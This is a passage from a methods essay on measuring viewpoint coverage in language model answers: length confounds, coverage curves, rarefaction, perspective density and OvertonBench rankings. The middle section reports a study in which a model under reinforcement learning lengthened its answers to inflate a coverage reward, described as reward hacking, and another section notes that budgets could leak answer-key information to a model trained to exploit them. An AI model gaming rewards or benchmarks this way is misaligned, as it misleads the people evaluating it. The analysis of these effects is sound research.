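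Hu and colleagues take the large gaps between the length-controlled figures and people's verdicts on the ordinary baseline as a sign that regression is unreliable. That comparison is unfair, because the regression estimates what would happen if both answers had the same length, while people were judging answers of different lengths. People's verdicts on the matched pairs are a better comparison. The length-controlled figures differ from those verdicts by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, which is still clearly worse than matching.

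Matching also reduced the apparent benefit of direct preference optimization, a training method that tends to make answers longer. The training raised the largest Tülu 2 model's average answer length from 184 to 267 words. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the ordinary baseline and by 7.0 against matched baselines. Matching reduced the smallest model's gain from 4.7 points to 3.2.

Bands 200 words wide are too coarse for measuring coverage. Answers of 205 and 395 words count as matched, but at 25 words per statement they contain about 8 and 16 statements. In the earlier six-position example, expected coverage at those lengths is 0.69 and 0.85. Bands of 25 or 50 words would make these differences much smaller.

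A coverage score doesn't need a baseline answer, so an evaluator could instead sample several answers from each model and compare those with similar lengths. This fails if the models' lengths barely overlap. Suppose one model's answers run from 120 to 260 words and another's from 240 to 500. The only matches are the first model's longest answers and the second's shortest, which aren't typical of either model. The long ones may come from questions where the first model gave unusually many views, and the short ones from questions where the second gave few. Pairing answers to the same question helps with this but leaves even fewer matches.

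### One budget does not suit every question

Each of the 15 political questions in OvertonBench has between 3 and 19 reference positions, with an average of 9.6. A 150-word answer has 50 words for each of the 3 positions on transgender rights, but only about 8 for each of the 19 on firing government workers.

The next table shows the highest coverage an answer could reach if every position took 25 words and the answer contained nothing else. The last column is the average over all 15 questions, based on the numbers of positions that Poole-Dayan and colleagues published.

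| Budget | Positions that fit | Transgender rights (3) | Mass deportations (11) | Firing government workers (19) | Average of 15 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 words | 3 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 150 words | 6 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 300 words | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 475 words | 19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 150 words, even a perfectly efficient model would average only 0.70. A single budget also separates models poorly on some questions. Several models may cover every position if the budget is generous for the question, and if it is very tight, a model that knows 19 positions can't score higher than one that knows 6.

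Real scores depend less on the number of positions than this arithmetic suggests. Across OvertonBench's 60 questions, the correlation between the number of positions and coverage averaged only −0.17, ranging from −0.05 for DeepSeek R1 to −0.29 for DeepSeek V3. OpenAI's o4-mini covered 12 of 17 positions on defunding the police but only 1 of 3 on transgender rights. When a question has many groups, some probably hold similar views, and one passage can satisfy several at once. The table's figure of 25 words per position is therefore a better fit for a containment judge with clearly separate positions than for people's ratings.

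### Scaling the budget to the question

An evaluator could instead allow 25 words per position plus 25 for an introduction. The question on transgender rights would then get 100 words, and the one on firing government workers would get 500. Every answer would have room for full coverage, so a low score would mean that the model missed views or used its space badly.

But the word limit now carries information about the answer key, since a 500-word limit suggests that the question has many sides. If the formula is public, the model can calculate the exact number by subtracting 25 from 500 and dividing by 25. A single limit may not reveal much to a model that hasn't been exposed to the formula, but a developer could train a model to use it. Ordinary users don't supply this hint, so scores with scaled budgets may overstate how many views the model would give them.

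The number of positions is uncertain because it depends partly on the grouping algorithm's settings. Where Poole-Dayan and colleagues allowed groups of one, a scaled budget gives a view held by one participant as much space as a view held by most.

An evaluator can scale the word budget to the number of positions on a question without revealing that number to the model. Every model answers every question at, say, 100, 200, 300 and 500 words, so the limit is unrelated to the question. The evaluator then selects the answers whose budget fits the number of positions. This takes four times as many answers, but the same answers can be used to draw coverage curves.

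A fixed budget remains the better choice for measuring what a reader gets in a minute of reading. The reader's time doesn't grow with the number of positions, and a model that can't fit them all has to prioritize.

### Coverage curves

A coverage curve plots coverage against answer length or response budget. Each point is a model's average coverage over the same questions at one budget. The evaluator should plot each point at the average length the model actually wrote, since a model told to write 200 words may write 230.

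Suppose Model A expresses one of four positions in every statement, each equally often, but never expresses the other two of six. Model B expresses each of the six positions in 10% of its statements and uses the remaining 40% for background. At 25 words per statement, the formula for expected coverage gives these invented curves:

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.46 | 0.34 |
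| 200 words | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 400 words | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 800 words | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The curves cross at a little over 225 words. Model A covers more views in a short answer, but its curve levels off at 0.67 because the model never mentions two of the positions. Model B covers fewer views in short answers but nearly all of them in long ones. Which model is more pluralistic therefore depends on answer length. A is the better choice for a company that wants short answers, and B is better for a student who wants a full survey of the debate.

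If one curve is higher at every budget tested, the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of budget within that range. If the curves cross, the ranking changes with the budget, and neither a comparison at one budget nor an average shows this. Over all four budgets in the table, B averages 0.67 and A averages 0.60, but over the first two, A leads by 0.53 to 0.46. An evaluator who wants a single number should choose the budget before seeing the results and explain why it suits the intended use.

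Small crossings may be noise. With 60 questions, the 95% intervals around each model's deviation from the average in OvertonBench were roughly ±0.03 to ±0.04. The 0.03 gap between A and B at 200 words would be hard to detect with that many questions, but the gaps of 0.12 and 0.15 on either side would probably be clear. Because all the models answer the same questions, the evaluator can resample the questions many times and see how often the curves still cross.

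With a perfect containment judge, a curve should rise or stay level, apart from chance differences between separate answers. With human ratings, it could also fall, because added views can dilute earlier ones. Collecting those ratings would be expensive, because eight models at four budgets produce 32 answers to each question, whereas OvertonBench's participants rated 8.

Cutting one long answer at several points takes less compute than generating a separate answer for each budget, but the resulting curve shows how early the views appear in that answer. Separate answers are better for seeing how the model uses the space when it is told the limit in advance.

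### Rarefaction

Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare the number of species in two places. If one team catches 1,000 insects and another catches 200, the larger catch will usually contain more species even if both places are equally diverse. Rarefaction estimates how many species a random sample of 200 from the larger catch would contain.

For coverage, statements take the place of insects and reference positions take the place of species. Suppose an answer contains $N$ statements that match reference positions, $N_k$ of which express position $k$. If someone picks $n$ of the statements at random, without picking any statement twice, the expected number of different positions among them is

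$$E[\text{positions}]=\sum_k\left[1-\frac{\binom{N-N_k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that the sample misses position $k$. It equals the number of ways to choose $n$ statements from those that don't express position $k$, divided by the number of ways to choose $n$ from all the statements.

If an answer has ten statements, split 5, 3, 1 and 1 across four positions, there are 210 possible random samples of four statements.

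| Position | Statements in the answer | Samples that miss it | Probability of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 0.98 |
| Second | 3 | 35 | 0.83 |
| Third | 1 | 126 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 1 | 126 | 0.40 |

The probabilities add up to about 2.6 positions. If the question has six reference positions, the full answer's coverage is 0.67 and its rarefied coverage is about 0.43. A four-statement answer from another model that covers three positions has a coverage of 0.50. This shorter answer scores lower than the full answer before rarefaction and higher after it.

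Rarefaction doesn't predict what the first model would write if asked to be brief, because a model doesn't shorten its answer by deleting statements at random. It might drop the repetitions and give each of the four positions one sentence, or it might keep only the majority view and three arguments for it. The brief answer could therefore cover anything from one position to four, and we can't tell from the estimate of 2.6 which strategy the model would use. The brief answer might also include a position that the long one left out.

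Rarefaction measures how evenly an answer spreads its statements over positions, at an equal number of statements. The result depends on the judge. A position with a single statement adds $n/N$ to the estimate, or 0.4 in this example, so one false match noticeably raises the rarefied count. The result also changes if the evaluator splits a long sentence into two statements. Rarefaction can only estimate smaller samples, so it provides no information about views that might have appeared in a longer answer.

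### Equal numbers of texts

The method suits sets of answers better. If a researcher samples 300 answers from a model under the same settings, a random 100 of them resemble what the model would have produced in 100 attempts.

Researchers can also avoid the calculation by collecting sets of equal size. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* does this with book reviews. For each book, the team used 1,000 human reviews to define clusters of topics and perspectives, and held out another 500 for comparison. On 10 of the 100 books, they compared 300 reviews from each model with 300 held-out human reviews. They found that new reviews added little after about 100, so they generated only 100 per model for each book in the full set.

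The held-back human reviews are a benchmark for how much a set of that size can cover. Each book had five clusters of perspectives, and these reviews covered 97.6% of them on average. The models covered between 28.5% and 51.6%, depending on the model and prompt. The small number of reviews therefore can't explain the models' lower coverage.

These figures describe sets of texts, so a model could get full coverage by writing 100 one-sided reviews, each from a different perspective. The figures therefore can't replace a measure of Overton pluralism in a single answer.

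Equal numbers of reviews also don't guarantee equal amounts of text. The topic clusters group single sentences, so a model that writes ten sentences per review has twice as many chances to reach a topic as one that writes five. In their fan fiction test, Yang and colleagues controlled for both number and length by comparing equal numbers of texts, all 200 to 250 words long. They measured the share of human texts that had a similar text in a comparison set. That share was 88.5% when the comparison set was a second human sample, and it averaged 46.7% for the models. The human texts were excerpts from fiction written for other fans, while the models wrote complete short stories on request, so some of the remaining gap may come from the different tasks.

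## Measuring perspective density

Perspective density is the number of distinct viewpoints an answer states per 100 words. An evaluator can calculate it for answers of any length, so the models don't have to write new ones under a limit. The calculation starts from the answer instead of the reference list:

1. Split the answer into statements, usually sentences or clauses.
2. Extract the viewpoint from each statement that contains one, and set the other statements aside.
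3. Merge viewpoints that differ only in wording.
4. Count the viewpoints that remain, divide by the number of words in the whole answer, and multiply by 100.
5. Compare each remaining viewpoint with the reference positions.

### Extracting and merging viewpoints

Step 2 matters most when answers come in different formats. *More Is Not More* (2026) compares the diversity of opinions in separate paragraphs, conversations and group discussions written by language models. Group discussions contain a lot of social talk, such as one speaker agreeing with another, so the study first used a language model to reduce each response to single opinions. It also reports opinions per thousand characters, which is almost the same as perspective density. The word count in step 4 should still include the text that step 2 sets aside, because density is supposed to penalize long introductions and empty caveats.

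Some questions already name positions. OvertonBench's gun-control question mentions both stricter laws and Second Amendment rights, so an answer that opens by restating the question could get credit for two viewpoints in its first sentence. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) dealt with a similar problem in medical advice by dropping sentences whose vocabulary closely matched the case description or the options offered. An evaluator also needs a rule for views that an answer mentions only to reject, because counting them would give a one-sided essay credit for every position it attacks.

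Merging redundant perspectives is difficult. Fu and colleagues built their reference lists from an existing dataset of machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed, and found at least one redundant perspective in 16,123 of 31,028 lists. To find the duplicates, they used a similarity model to flag pairs scoring above 0.65, then asked a language model three times whether each pair meant the same thing and took the majority answer. On 100 flagged pairs that people had labeled by hand, the model they chose, Qwen3-14B, was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Two evaluators who use different models for this step could therefore get quite different densities for the same answer.

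### Validity and uniqueness

Suppose an answer of $L$ words states $V$ viewpoints before merging and $D$ after merging, and $m$ of those $D$ match different positions on a reference list of $K$. Then

$$\text{Uniqueness}=\frac{D}{V}\qquad \text{Validity}=\frac{m}{D}\qquad \text{Density}=\frac{100\,D}{L}$$

Coverage is $m/K$, so it has the same numerator as validity. Wu and Bodhwani point out that evaluators must merge paraphrases, or the same position will count several times. Evaluators should do this before they calculate validity. An answer with three valid viewpoints and one invalid one has a validity of 0.75. If it repeated each valid viewpoint once and nobody merged the copies, its validity would rise to 6/7, or 0.86.

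Dividing coverage by length is different because it ignores everything that isn't on the reference list. The formulas make the relationship exact:

$$\text{Density}\times\text{Validity}=\frac{100\,m}{L}=100\,K\times\frac{\text{Coverage}}{L}$$

The coverage-to-length ratio therefore reflects only the valid part of density. The table applies the formulas to two invented answers to a question with six reference positions.

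| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 120 | 300 |
| Viewpoints before merging | 5 | 9 |
| Distinct viewpoints | 4 | 6 |
| Distinct viewpoints on the reference list | 3 | 5 |
| Uniqueness | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Validity | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| **Density per 100 words** | **3.3** | **2.0** |
| **Coverage** | **0.50** | **0.83** |

A scores higher on density, and B scores higher on coverage. If the aim is Overton pluralism, B is the better answer because its reader sees two more of the reference positions. A's higher density matters to someone who will read only 120 words of either.

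Suppose A gains a 15-word sentence with a view that isn't on the list. Its density rises from 3.3 to 3.7 because density counts the new view, while its coverage per 100 words falls from 0.42 to 0.37 because that ratio counts only the added words. Validity falls to 0.60, so the evaluator can tell that the gain in density came from outside the reference set.

A model can score low on validity because it states views that people hold but the human sample missed. If 2% of the population holds a view, there is a 30% chance that it will be missing from a random sample of 60 people, roughly the number OvertonBench has per question. A model that stated the view would then lose validity for it. People should therefore read the unmatched viewpoints before treating them as errors.

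High validity also means less if the reference list is weak. After removing duplicates, Fu and colleagues had 3,284 lists with only three or four perspectives, so they used a language model to add more, which people then checked and edited. A match with one of these additions may partly show that two language models produce similar ideas. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that datasets record who proposed and who validated each viewpoint, which would at least let evaluators identify such matches.

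Density is most useful for judging what an answer gains from extra length. Suppose a model states three distinct viewpoints in a 150-word answer and four in a 300-word answer. The additional 150 words have a density of 0.67 viewpoints per 100 words, compared with 2.0 for the shorter answer. If the longer answer still states only three, the additional text has a density of zero and is all padding. This comparison requires an extractor that doesn't count a repeated viewpoint as a new one, but it doesn't require a reference list.

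### Training without a uniqueness reward

Fu and colleagues used uniqueness to train models as well as to evaluate them. They trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer's score was the sum of rewards for coverage and uniqueness, plus a small reward for correct formatting.

On a question with five reference perspectives, the second, third and fourth matches each added 0.3 to the score, and the fifth added nothing. Uniqueness added at most 0.3, and one duplicate in a list of six viewpoints lowered the score by 0.1. A distinct viewpoint that matched no reference didn't lower the score, so the model could list extra views as guesses. The published answer about video games may be an example. It gave ten perspectives on a question with five references, so its validity can't be higher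 than 0.5.

To find out what the uniqueness reward contributed, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with four balances between coverage and uniqueness. The test scores in the table are average entailment scores from an NLI model, from 0 to 100. They indicate how strongly the answers imply the reference perspectives, so they are related to coverage but aren't the share of positions covered.

| Weight on coverage : uniqueness | Test score, 5 references | Test score, 10 references | Uniqueness, 5 references | Uniqueness, 10 references |
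|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 53.9 | 42.1 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| 5 : 1 | 54.6 | 42.3 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| 3 : 1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| 1 : 1 | 43.7 | 32.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

Answers kept getting longer only in the run without the uniqueness reward, and the two runs diverged after about 20 training steps. Neither the prompt nor the reward mentioned length. Fu and colleagues describe the growth as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its developers didn't intend. They think the model was adding words to increase coverage instead of finding new perspectives.

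The test scores support part of this. The model that wrote more did no better and repeated itself more often. But if the uniqueness figure is the average share of distinct viewpoints, only about one in 12 of its viewpoints was a duplicate, compared with about one in 43 for the model with the reward. Duplicates alone are unlikely to explain a large increase in length. Some of the other words may have gone into longer explanations, which count as padding here because they add no new viewpoint. Some may have gone into new viewpoints that matched no reference, which are not padding. Validity scores for the two runs would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper doesn't report them.

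Increasing the weight on uniqueness, from a ratio of 5:1 to 1:1, raised uniqueness by 1.3 points on five-reference questions but lowered the test score by 10.9 points. This is probably because the easiest way to avoid duplicates is to state fewer viewpoints, and an answer with only one viewpoint has perfect uniqueness. A model trained on density alone could also score well by stating fewer viewpoints.

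Each trained model writes a list of perspectives and then a summary for the user. The published average for the trained Qwen2.5-3B, 327 tokens, covers only the summary, so it should be compared with care to the 897 tokens that OpenAI's GPT-OSS averaged when explicitly asked for many perspectives. In the video game answer, the list has about 290 words and the summary about 270. Ten perspectives therefore give a density of 3.7 per 100 words for the summary alone and 1.8 for the whole output. The first figure is right for a chatbot that hides the list, and the second for one that shows it.

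### How finely to divide the views

Density also depends on what counts as one viewpoint. The video game answer has ten perspectives, but three of them (autonomy, a right to leisure and a right to privacy) all mean roughly that people may spend their free time as they like. Happiness, self-care and work-life balance could be merged into well-being, and productivity, responsibility and the duty to contribute into an obligation to work. With personal growth, the answer would then have four viewpoints instead of ten.

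With this coarser division, the summary's density falls from 3.7 to 1.5 and the list's uniqueness from 1.0 to 0.4. An evaluator who cared only about whether the answer supports or opposes gaming would count two viewpoints in the same text, for a density of 0.7.

The viewpoints counted in an answer should be as fine-grained as the positions in the reference list. If they are finer, one-to-one matching will credit only one of several related views, and validity will fall. Wu and Bodhwani describe a similar problem in systems that combine perspectives with equal weight, where splitting one perspective in two can double its influence even though people's beliefs haven't changed.

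Clustering software can choose the number of groups, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* uses an algorithm that finds dense groups of similar sentences without being told how many to find, and excludes sentences that fit none of them. This may exclude unusual views, even though the main advantage of measuring density is that it can count views outside the reference set. Yang and colleagues compare model texts with individual human texts instead of using categories, so their method can't count viewpoints.

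An evaluator can at least apply the same extraction and merging rules to the answers and the references, and set those rules before seeing any scores. Reporting density at both a stricter and a looser merging threshold would also help. If two models swap ranks between the two thresholds, their ranking depends on how finely the evaluator divided the debate.

### Why density favors bare lists

An answer that names all six reference positions in 30 words has a density of 20 and perfect coverage, validity and uniqueness. It could still be useless to a reader who wants to know why people hold those positions. A seven-word sentence with one viewpoint has a density of 14, more than four times that of Answer A.

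A new viewpoint raises density only if it takes fewer words than the answer's current average per viewpoint. Answer A uses 30 words per viewpoint. If it added a careful 50-word account of a fourth reference position, its coverage would rise from 0.50 to 0.67, but its density would fall from 3.3 to 2.9. Density therefore shares the main fault of the coverage-to-length ratio, and it can't rank answers by itself.

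Perspective density may also carry no information beyond length. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) measured something similar, the number of keywords per word of text. The software limited how many keywords it extracted, and all but the shortest answers came close to the limit. Density was therefore roughly a constant divided by length, and its rank correlation with length was about −1. The team rightly did not treat it as separate evidence that some answers were more efficient.

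Perspective density, the number of distinct viewpoints divided by the number of words, would fall as answers got longer if the extractor stopped at ten viewpoints, or if every model stated about six views regardless of length. An evaluator can check for this by calculating the correlation between density and word count. Publishing the viewpoint and word counts separately is safer still, since readers can calculate density themselves.

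A fixed response budget removes the advantage of very short answers. If all the answers have the same length, density ranks them in the same order as the number of distinct viewpoints. A bare list of positions would still score well, because a model could use the remaining words for more positions instead of reasons.

### Mentioning a view and giving it space

A viewpoint counts the same toward density whether the answer gives it ten words or a hundred. In their study of medical advice, Chandak and colleagues measured both whether answers mentioned a viewpoint and how much space they gave it. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favored different values. In one, an involuntary psychiatric hold promoted the patient's welfare and protection from harm but violated autonomy and justice. Twelve models answered each case ten times, in the role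 of an experienced physician.

A language model then tagged each sentence with the values it discussed. The coverage score is the share of relevant values that an answer mentions at least once, with the two recommendations weighted equally. It averaged 0.86 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.90). The emphasis score replaces each yes-or-no mention with the value's normalized share of the answer's sentences. It averaged 0.61 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.63). Chandak and colleagues suggest that models may write more about the values behind the option they chose.

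The gap between coverage and emphasis is good evidence that mentioning a value and giving it space are different things, but weaker evidence of favoritism. Emphasis can never be higher than coverage, because an unmentioned value gets 0 on both and a mentioned one gets 1 for coverage and at most 1 for emphasis. The emphasis score also averages the two sides, so 0.61 for each would give the same result as 0.90 for one and 0.32 for the other. Separate scores for the chosen and rejected options would show whether there is favoritism.

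The tags contain errors too. Two reviewers each judged the tags correct in about 86% of 1,119 sentences, but didn't look for missing tags. The software sometimes attached values to headings or routine follow-up plans. One wrong tag is enough to count a value as covered, so these errors could inflate coverage, especially in long answers.

To include space in a viewpoint count, an evaluator could borrow a formula that ecologists use for species. If $s_i$ is the share of an answer's viewpoint text that concerns viewpoint $i$, then

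$$\text{Effective number of viewpoints}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

A 120-word answer that gives 30 words to each of four viewpoints has an effective number of viewpoints of 4. If it gives 90 words to one viewpoint and 10 to each of the others, the effective number is 1.7. Both answers have a density of 3.3 viewpoints per 100 words. Padding about the dominant view lowers the effective number even if the evaluator doesn't divide by length.

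Equal space isn't always the right target, though. Overton pluralism doesn't require it, and a view that 5% of people hold may not need a quarter of the answer. Some views also take more words to explain than others.

The judge can be instructed to consider prominence without such a formula. In their adjusted version of OvertonBench, Fu and colleagues told the judge to rate a matching view 3 if it is diluted or buried, and 4, the threshold for coverage, only if it is clear and sufficiently prominent. An evaluator could test whether the judge follows this rule by adding 200 words about other positions to an answer and checking whether the rating for the original view falls.

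## What length does to model comparisons

Most readers see coverage scores as a ranking of models, and any effect of length on the scores carries over into the ranking. Two published comparisons are detailed enough to check for this effect. OvertonBench ranks eight models by human ratings but doesn't report answer lengths. Fu and colleagues' comparison of trained and prompted models reports both scores and lengths.

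### OvertonBench's ranking

The table gives the scores that Poole-Dayan and colleagues published, which they adjusted for the difficulty of each question. The last column weights each position by the number of people who hold it.

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 other questions | Weighted, all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.440 |
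| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.429 |

The overall scores average 0.391. DeepSeek V3 is 0.026 above that average, but the 95% interval for its advantage runs from −0.012 to 0.063, so it may not be above average. Second and seventh place are only 0.020 apart, which is less than the margin of error for any of the models. Even Gemma's difference from the average (p = 0.016) would not pass a standard correction for testing eight models, which requires a p-value below about 0.006.

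DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini reverse order between the two question sets, and the rank correlation between the sets across all eight models is −0.64. With so few models, that could still be chance, but the two sets certainly don't rank the models similarly on pluralism.

The overall winner therefore depends on the mix of questions. Political questions make up 25% of the benchmark. If they made up more than about 42%, o4-mini's unadjusted score would overtake DeepSeek V3's. An earlier workshop version by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 participants and 30 political questions, ranked o4-mini first. It also grouped participants by the stance they chose (liberal, conservative or neutral) instead of by their votes.

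### Does length explain the ranking?

The published results don't show how answer length affects model comparisons. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no answer lengths, mention no length instruction to the models, and leave the effect of verbosity to future work.

Their adjustment for question difficulty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Model A always writes 400 words and Model B always writes 200:

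| | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 400 words | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Model B, 200 words | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Both models score 0.20 lower on the hard question than on the easy one, so the question terms in the regression account for that drop. A leads by 0.10 on both questions, so the regression attributes the whole lead to the model. The result would be the same whether A had a wider range of views, used its space better or wrote twice as much. Adding questions wouldn't separate these explanations, because A would write 400 words on the new questions too.

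Some published numbers look like effects of length, but other explanations fit them equally well. DeepSeek R1 ranks second in the unweighted ranking and seventh in the weighted one. Long answers could explain the drop, since extra statements mostly add rare positions, which add little to a weighted score. But R1 may instead be worse at satisfying large groups, and the argument about rare positions may not apply to human ratings of whole answers.

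The size of the groups it satisfied explains o4-mini's lead on political questions better than length does. One question asked whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. In excerpts on a poster by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, o4-mini argues for strict rules and says that the long-term gains outweigh the costs, while Llama 4 Maverick recommends a balanced approach. The answer from o4-mini satisfied a group of 49 people, and Maverick's satisfied a group of three. Each answer covered one position, so their unweighted scores were equal. But o4-mini's weighted coverage was 0.80, and no other model's was above 0.05.

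The same thing happened on gun control, where only o4-mini satisfied the 61% who wanted stricter laws. o4-mini seems to have done well partly by arguing for what most participants believed, which a model can do in a short or long answer. Fu and colleagues similarly note that OvertonBench's original judge prompt often favors answers that take one side.

The prompts may also have differed between models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say their comparison with the Model Slant study uses some of the same answers. DeepSeek V3 wasn't in that study, so its political answers must have come from another source. If the two sources used different instructions about length or format, V3's last place on political questions could be partly due to its prompt.

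The released dataset includes the models' answers, so anyone can count the words. A useful first check is whether o4-mini writes unusually long answers on politics and DeepSeek V3 unusually long ones on everything else. If neither does, length is unlikely to explain the reversal.

### The best of eight answers

The combined score of 0.687 takes each group's best rating from the eight answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use it to show that even the eight models together leave much of the Overton window uncovered. A single answer cannot realistically be expected to match it, because the combined score draws on eight times as much text. If the answers averaged 300 words, it would reflect 2,400.

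The combined score can be higher than any single model's score, as it was on the question about transgender rights. No model covered more than one of the three positions, but Llama 3.3 satisfied a group with 81% of participants and three other models satisfied a group with 17%, so together the answers covered at least two. On gun control, however, o4-mini covered two positions and the other seven answers added none.

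Taking the best of eight ratings also makes the combined score more vulnerable to noise, because a group with only one member counts as covered if that person rated any of the eight answers 4 or 5.

Even so, 0.687 is low for eight answers. If each answer had an independent 39% chance of covering each position, eight answers would cover 98% of the positions. Two would cover 63% and three 77%, so the eight real answers did about as well as two or three independent ones. Either the models tend to satisfy the same groups, or some positions are hard for all of them to represent.

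To find out how much of the combined score comes from using different models, researchers could compare it with the best of eight answers from one model. Both sets would have eight chances to satisfy each group, and their total length could be similar. If the mixed set still scored higher, that would be better evidence that the models offer different views.

### Scores for newer models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used their LLM judge to score three more models from 2025 on the 15 political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188. They concluded that o4-mini, at 0.362, was still the most pluralistic model on these questions.

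This ranking appears to mix scores based on human ratings with scores based on the judge's. All eight original models score exactly 0.004 higher than they did with human ratings, so their scores evidently still come from people, with a small shift from refitting the regression. The three new models' scores come from the judge. In the earlier validation, o4-mini scored only 0.299 when the judge rated it. With that score, o4-mini would rank below both Grok-4 and GPT-5.1, and Gemini 3 Pro would still be last.

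The judge's scores differed from the human ones by 0.046 on average, so neither ranking is reliable at the top. Mixing the two kinds of scores also gives length another way to distort the comparison. If the judge has a verbosity bias, it affects only the three new models' scores, and a reader could mistake it for progress or decline between generations.

### Shorter answers that score higher

Fu and colleagues report average lengths as well as scores. The table shows seven of the systems they tested. The scores are again average entailment scores from an NLI model, not shares of positions covered.

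| System | What the prompt asked for | Average length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Detailed analysis from several perspectives | 897 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Detailed analysis from several perspectives | 806 | 21.2 |
| Modular Pluralism | A different perspective in each sentence | 784 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | Structured, comprehensive analysis | 349 (summary only) | 45.6 |
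| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | Structured, comprehensive analysis | 327 (summary only) | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | Structured, comprehensive analysis | 314 (summary only) | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | One paragraph | 162 | 16.6 |

Longer answers don't always score higher. GPT-OSS wrote the longest answers and scored 34.0, while the trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 46.7 with a much shorter summary. Across the seven systems, the rank correlation between length and score is −0.11.

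Llama 3.2 3B allows a cleaner comparison because the same base model appears twice. When prompted for several perspectives, it averaged 806 tokens per answer and scored 21.2. After training, it averaged 349 tokens and scored 45.6. This is consistent with the argument that more statements bring more chances to cover a position, which applies when the model's tendency to express each position stays fixed, because training changed that tendency.

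The published lengths overstate the difference because they leave out the list of perspectives that each trained model writes before its summary. If that list is usually slightly longer than the summary, as in the video game answer, the trained Qwen2.5-3B writes about 680 tokens in total and the trained Llama about 720. Both totals are still below the prompted models' 897 and 806 tokens, but only slightly in Llama's case.

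The prompts make it hard to isolate the effect of length. One baseline prompt asks for an analysis in a single paragraph, while the other asks for a detailed analysis in several paragraphs and from several perspectives. Switching from the first to the second raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 16.6 to 27.2 and Llama's from 17.4 to 21.2. These gains could come from the extra space, the request for perspectives, or both. To separate them, researchers would need two more prompts, one asking for several perspectives in a single paragraph and one asking for a detailed analysis without mentioning perspectives.

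The prompt for several perspectives may also have misdirected the models by suggesting historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints. The reference lists come from a dataset organized around values, rights and duties, so a model that followed the prompt could spend several paragraphs on history and technology and match few of the listed viewpoints. The trained models, by contrast, had learned from thousands of examples in the same dataset.

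That advantage may be why the two systems rank in the opposite order on the adjusted version of OvertonBench, where GPT-OSS scored 0.421 and the trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.359. Under the adjusted prompt, the judge checks whether an answer contains a person's view, so longer answers have more chances to earn credit. But GPT-OSS is also a much larger model, and the paper doesn't report how long the answers were, so the contribution of length is unknown. The trained Llama still beat its prompted version on this test.

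The NLI model used for scoring also affects the ranking. On questions with ten reference perspectives, the trained Qwen2.5-3B beat Modular Pluralism by 42.3 to 37.2 with one NLI model and by 48.9 to 43.0 with another, but scored slightly lower with a third, at 25.8 to 26.0. Fu and colleagues describe their method as consistently better across these checks, but the third score is an exception.

The comparison is good evidence that one model can score higher than another with less text. It is much weaker evidence of how many more perspectives the same model would cover in a longer answer, because no system answered the same prompt at different lengths.

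### How a ranking can reverse

Comparing models at their usual answer lengths uses one point from each model's coverage curve, and those points may be at different lengths. The next table uses invented numbers to show what this can hide.

| Model | Coverage at 100 words | Coverage at 200 words | Coverage at 400 words | Usual length | Coverage at usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 100 words | 0.40 |
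| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 200 words | 0.45 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 400 words | 0.50 |

When the models answer at their usual lengths, C ranks first, B second and A third, but C leads only because it writes four times as much as A. C has the lowest coverage at every budget in the table, and with budgets of 100 or 200 words the ranking is reversed.

A and B also change places between 200 and 400 words, because their coverage curves cross.

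None of these rankings is wrong. People who don't ask the models for a particular length do see the most positions from C. But it would be a mistake to publish only the last column and conclude that C can draw on the widest range of views.

If the models in OvertonBench chose their own answer lengths, its scores are like those in the last column of this table. The real ranking might stay the same at every length budget, or it might change with the budget, as the ranking in this table does.

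### Choosing a remedy

The three remedies for a length confound answer different questions about the same models:

| Remedy | What it holds fixed | What it rewards | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing by length | The length at which it compares scores, by calculation | More coverage than expected for the answer's length | When the answers already exist and the models' lengths overlap |
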